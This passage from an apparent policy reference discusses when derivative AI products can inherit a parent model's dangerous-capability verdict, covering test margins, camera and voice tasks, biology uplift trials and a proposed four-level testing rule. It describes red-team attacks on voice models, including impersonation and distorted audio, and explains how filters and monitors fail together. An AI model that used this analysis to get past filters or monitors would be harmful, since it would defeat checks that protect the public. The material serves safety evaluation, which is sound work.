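### The margin for a capability test

In a capability test, a higher score means more danger, so the developer needs an upper bound on the derivative's gain over the parent. The margin can't exceed the parent's distance from the alert level. If the parent scores 48 percent and the alert level is 60 percent, about 215 questions per model would usually be enough to rule out a 12-point gain, provided the two models are equally capable. If the parent scores 58 percent, the margin is at most 2 points, and the developer needs about 7,500 questions per model without pairing.

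Few expert-written threat tests are nearly that large. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions. If a parent and its derivative each answered half of them correctly, an unpaired comparison could rule out only gains larger than about 6.5 points. Asking each question several times reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers on its score. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowered the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. To detect differences too small for repeated sampling to reveal, the developer needs more questions.

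Pooling questions from different fields would enlarge the sample but could hide a change in one field. Kaplan found that one shortcut for running a model faster lowered quality by 0.7 points on English prose and 2.5 on multi-step mathematics. Testing a parent close to the alert level in biology may therefore require more virology questions than its testers have.

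## Tests the parent model never took

Text tests converted into speech or images can only measure help that a user could also have got by typing. They miss the kind of help given by LabOS, the smart-glasses system for laboratory work. Scientific American reported that a camera films the wearer's hands, and if they reach for the wrong tube, the display flashes a warning before they make the mistake. A developer could convert its whole biology test into speech and images, get the same scores as in text, and still not know whether continuous monitoring by a model helps a novice.

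To check premise 3, that the new channel opens no new route to harm, a developer has to test the model on tasks that exist only in that channel or run trials with people. If the release depends on safeguards, the developer also has to attack the finished product.

### Tasks that exist only in the new channel

For a model that watches laboratory work through a camera, a test could have four steps:

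1. Experts choose a harmless procedure that needs the same manual skills as a dangerous one.
2. Staff film novices carrying it out, mistakes included. Experts mark when each mistake first becomes visible and what correction would save the experiment.
3. The developer plays the films in real time to a version of the model that does not refuse. Separately, it gives the same model whatever the novice would have typed at that moment, if anything.
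4. Graders count the mistakes that the model caught in time, the ones it missed, and its false warnings.

False warnings matter because most steps in a procedure go right. Suppose a novice makes 2 mistakes in 40 steps, and the model catches 90 percent of mistakes but also wrongly flags 10 percent of correct steps. On average, it gives 1.8 useful warnings and 3.8 false ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings are wrong, and the novice can't tell which ones.

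The films should also show the actual equipment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes early sessions at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in which volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and audio. The model often told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. A written question about the same procedure would probably not have exposed this weakness.

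For a voice product without a camera, the equivalent task is a live conversation. An actor works on a scripted problem, describes it in a beginner's words, interrupts the model, and asks what to do next.

The difference between the live and typed results shows how much help the channel makes available, but not whether people would follow it. Most of the cost comes at the start, because the developer can reuse the films on later models as long as the films stay out of the training data.

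### The finished product with every safeguard on

A safeguard verdict is about the whole product, so someone has to test the whole product:

1. The developer sets it up as customers will get it, with its filters, monitors, account penalties and any other models it passes work to.
2. Testers pursue a harmful goal over whole conversations and several days. One team uses the new channel and an equally skilled team types to the parent, with the same number of hours.
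3. Experts judge everything each team obtained together, since harmless answers can add up to a dangerous one.
4. The developer records which safeguard stopped each attempt, then repeats some attempts with that safeguard off.

OpenAI did part of this for GPT-Live. Its internal and external testers attacked the voice models in several languages, with attempts that included impersonation, scams and distorted audio. They tested without system-level protections to find weaknesses in the models' own safety training. OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust. This is a good way to improve a model, but the card gives no result for the models, filters and monitors working together.

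Testing each layer separately cannot fill that gap. Suppose a voice model wrongly answers 3 percent of dangerous requests and a monitor misses 10 percent of dangerous answers. If the failures are unrelated, 0.3 percent of requests get through. But subtle requests may defeat both layers. If the monitor misses half of the model's dangerous answers, 1.5 percent get through, five times as many. The filters on ChatGPT Images 2.0 showed this pattern when they missed a larger share of the forbidden images that remained in thinking mode.

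Whole-product testing takes weeks of skilled work and cannot start until the product is nearly finished, when the pressure to launch is greatest.

### Randomized trials

Only a trial with people can show whether they turn a model's help into results. To test a new modality, a trial needs three groups: one with no AI, one that types to a model, and one that uses the same model through the new modality. The steps are:

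1. Researchers choose harmless tasks and register the criteria for success before the trial starts.
2. They assign novices to the groups at random and remove the model's refusals.
3. Participants work without other help, and graders who do not know anyone's group assess the results.
4. Researchers compare each AI group with the group that had no AI, which measures uplift, and then compare the two AI groups with each other.

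Premise 3 depends on the last comparison, which was missing from the cleanroom test of the APEX headset.

The best existing template is Active Site's trial of 153 novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. For eight weeks, participants used low-risk materials to work on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The researchers gave participants goals but no protocols, so they had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

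The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The figures below are the percentage of each group that succeeded.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82 | 78 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69 | 55 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 | 18 |
| Virus production (core) | 18 | 12 |
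| Measuring RNA | 10 | 7 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but the interval includes no benefit.

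### What the trial could detect, and in which modality

Participants had laptops and smartphones, and 60 percent of the AI group uploaded images for the models to analyse. Hong and colleagues give no figures for speech or live video. The trial is evidence about typed help with optional images, so a developer can't use it to show that speech or live video adds nothing.

The number of images people uploaded did not predict their success at cell culture. This is weak evidence about whether photographs help, because participants chose when to send them, and those in trouble may have sent more. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey manual skills better than text, and mention augmented reality as a way to make AI more useful to novices. Their suggestion is a reason to test live video, though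 ordinary videos may already supply much of the benefit.

The trial was also too small given how few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Only 6.6 percent of the internet group did. At that rate, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to about 12 percent completion, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17 percent. The result makes a very large effect unlikely, but the trial would usually have missed a doubling.

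Suppose 5 percent of people complete the tasks when they type to a model and 10 percent do so with a voice and camera. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual two-sided 5 percent level, the number of people in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

Hong and colleagues' stricter planning requirement, a 90 percent chance of detection with a one-sided test, would raise the size of each group from 430 to about 470. Even with 430 in each, three groups would need 1,290 people, who would spend about 200,000 hours in the laboratory if each attended for the full 156 hours. The original trial took at most 24,000. No developer could do this for every voice update, and the models would be out of date before the results came in.

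Researchers need fewer participants if they choose an easier task. Detecting a difference as large as the one in cell culture, 69 percent versus 55 percent, takes about 200 people per group. But as Active Site points out, success at one task is a less direct measure of whether someone could complete the whole sequence.

They can also run the trial on computer tasks instead of lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology tasks of this kind. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. An effect that large is much easier to detect, so a trial comparing voice with text on such tasks could be fairly cheap. But a camera probably adds least to computer tasks, so this trial would miss the effect that most needs testing.

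### An attempt to include voice and video

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of how GPT-4o could use vision and voice to help people with physical laboratory work. Los Alamos said earlier experiments had used written tasks and limited the models to text. R&D World quoted OpenAI's example of a user who shows GPT-4o their equipment on camera instead of describing the problem in writing.

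In the pilot that Romero-Severson and colleagues published, however, the AI group communicated with the model by typing. During preparation, volunteers had found the multimodal version distracting and mostly relied on its text. Some disliked the voice or the frequent questions, and others struggled to point the camera at their work. The researchers therefore switched to OpenAI's o1, a text reasoning model. They asked ten staff with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, randomly assigning them to use either o1 and the internet or the internet alone. Tests confirmed the protein for three of the five people with AI and two of the five without it. The groups were far too small to measure uplift, and experts had helped participants who got stuck.

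The early sessions are modest evidence that a voice and camera did not help novices much at that time. They do not support the same conclusion for later products, because the volunteers complained mainly about an interface that developers have since improved. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect vision and voice to be essential to the kind of laboratory assistant that would most help people with little skill.

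### How evaluators would use a few large trials

Evaluators disagree about what to do when trials are this expensive. Active Site wants researchers to repeat them regularly as models and multimodal interfaces improve. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that running a trial for every release is not viable, but that no single trial can serve as a lasting baseline, because even a change of interface could raise or lower uplift. They propose that a consortium run one or more large trials, identify the moments when AI helps people, and turn them into video, audio and text tests that developers can run on any later model.

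The Los Alamos proposal is more practical for individual releases, and it would give developers better native tasks than experts could invent. But its tests would cover only the kinds of help that appeared in the original trial. If participants had no live camera, nobody would have seen a live warning prevent a mistake, and the benchmark would not test for such warnings. Developers would therefore need Active Site's repeated trials to keep the tests current, and those trials would need to include a group that uses the new modality.

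The groups also differ on hypothesis testing. Hong and colleagues registered a hypothesis and tested it, whereas Romero-Severson and colleagues think such tests make little sense for uplift, because people vary too much and success is hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use a model and where they go wrong. This is a good way to find new routes to harm, but it cannot by itself justify inheriting the parent's verdict, because failing to see a new route in a small group does not show that the route's effect is below an acceptable limit.

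### A rule with four levels of testing

The rule below is a synthesis made for this reference, not an existing standard. For each premise in the argument for reuse, it requires the most easily obtained evidence that could show the premise to be false.

- **Inherit.** The developer reuses the verdict and publishes a written reason. The parent's verdict must be recent, its score must be well below the alert level, and neither the training nor the new channel may have a plausible connection to the danger.
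- **Repeat.** The developer runs the parent's tests on the derivative, converted if the channel is new. This applies when training or tools may have raised a capability (premise 2), or when a verdict depends on refusals that may not carry over (premise 4).
- **Native.** The developer also runs tasks made for the new channel, because the channel may help people in a way that typing could not (premise 3).
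- **Full.** The developer repeats the whole assessment. This applies when the parent's verdict is unsound or out of date (premise 1), when the cheaper tests cannot rule out a gain that would reach the alert level, or when native tasks reveal substantial new help.

"Well below" needs a definition, or developers will stretch it. It could mean that the parent scores further below the alert level than the largest gain the developer has measured on the same test between two closely related models. On OpenAI's cyber range, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 27 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex. By this definition, if a parent scored less than 27 points below an alert level on that test, a coding product built on it would need new tests rather than rely on the parent's verdict.

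The table applies the rule to a parent that is well below the threshold in every area.

| Change | Biology | Cyberattack | AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | Repeat for recorded speech; native for photographs or live video | Inherit for speech; repeat for images of screens | Inherit | Native if the model can hear or see the user's reactions |
| New output | Native for images, video or live spoken guidance | Inherit | Inherit | Native for speech or video |
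| Fine-tune | Repeat if the training covers science or laboratory work; otherwise inherit | Repeat if it covers code or tool use; otherwise inherit | Repeat if it covers code, tool use or research; otherwise inherit | Repeat if it changes the model's tone or how it tries to influence people; otherwise inherit |
| New tools | Repeat with the tools on | Repeat with the tools on | Repeat with the tools on | Inherit, unless the tools reveal personal details or contact people; then native |

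A product that combines several changes needs the most demanding test that any of them requires. If a voice assistant can also run code, for example, the fact that speech adds little to hacking is not enough reason to reuse the parent model's cyberattack verdict.

Developers can do some of this testing in advance. Google tries to test a model with the kinds of software and extra computation that later systems built on it are likely to use. If the parent's testers already gave it the tools that a new product adds, the product can inherit the parent's verdict. If that verdict depends on safeguards, the tests should cover refusals as well as capability, because *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that software built around a model can enable help that the model alone would refuse to give.

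The table is too lenient when the parent is close to a danger level. Derivatives of Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, should not inherit its verdict on weapons or cyberattack. The table is also too lenient when a release depends on safeguards. GPT-5.6 is High in biology and cybersecurity, so a version with any new input or output would need converted refusal tests and a whole-product test in both areas, even where the table lets it inherit the capability verdict.

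A developer could still abuse the rule by deciding too easily that a change has no plausible connection to a danger. Company rules have the same problem. A written reason doesn't remove it, but if outsiders can read the reason, they can dispute a judgement that would otherwise be private.

### What a published justification should contain

A justification could fit on one page. The example below covers a voice feature and one biology test, and all its details are invented.

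| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Comparison model | The parent, in the version released in March, at its highest reasoning setting and without refusals |
| Scores | Parent 48 percent; voice model 46 percent typed and 44 percent spoken, on 322 questions |
| Margin | The alert level is 60, so the parent is 12 points below it. The data rule out a gain of more than about 4.5 points |
| Untested assumptions | Live spoken guidance does not help novices at the bench more than text does |
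| Events that end the inheritance | A new tool, camera input, a different underlying model, a revised verdict on the parent, a serious incident, or six months without a review |

Readers can use the scores and margin to check whether the voice model could have reached the alert level, with the same non-inferiority reasoning as for a converted test. In this example, the model almost certainly could not have, at least on these questions. The fourth row is more important because it states an assumption that the score cannot test. Under the rule above, this developer would have to run native tasks before relying on that assumption.

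Developers already publish parts of such a page. Google DeepMind's cards for its audio models name the comparison models but contain no threat-test scores or margins. OpenAI promised to reassess GPT-Live's cybersecurity safeguards before enabling more tools, which identifies one event after which the parent model's verdict would no longer carry over. It did not promise to publish the reassessment.

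Some scores may be too sensitive to publish, such as those that show which stage of making a weapon a model handles best. A developer could then give the full scores to an outside evaluator and publish the evaluator's finding on whether the margin is wide enough.

A safety case can serve a similar purpose. Google may update its safety cases when monitoring after release reveals new information, including about incidents, and it sends material changes for internal review. This improves on the evaluators' proposals in one respect, because a trial or benchmark measures a model at one time, whereas a developer that maintains a safety case can notice when an assumption stops being true. But Google's audio products inherited their verdict from models that had reached no Critical Capability Level, so Google's rules did not require a safety case that it would have to reopen when it added a voice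 or camera.
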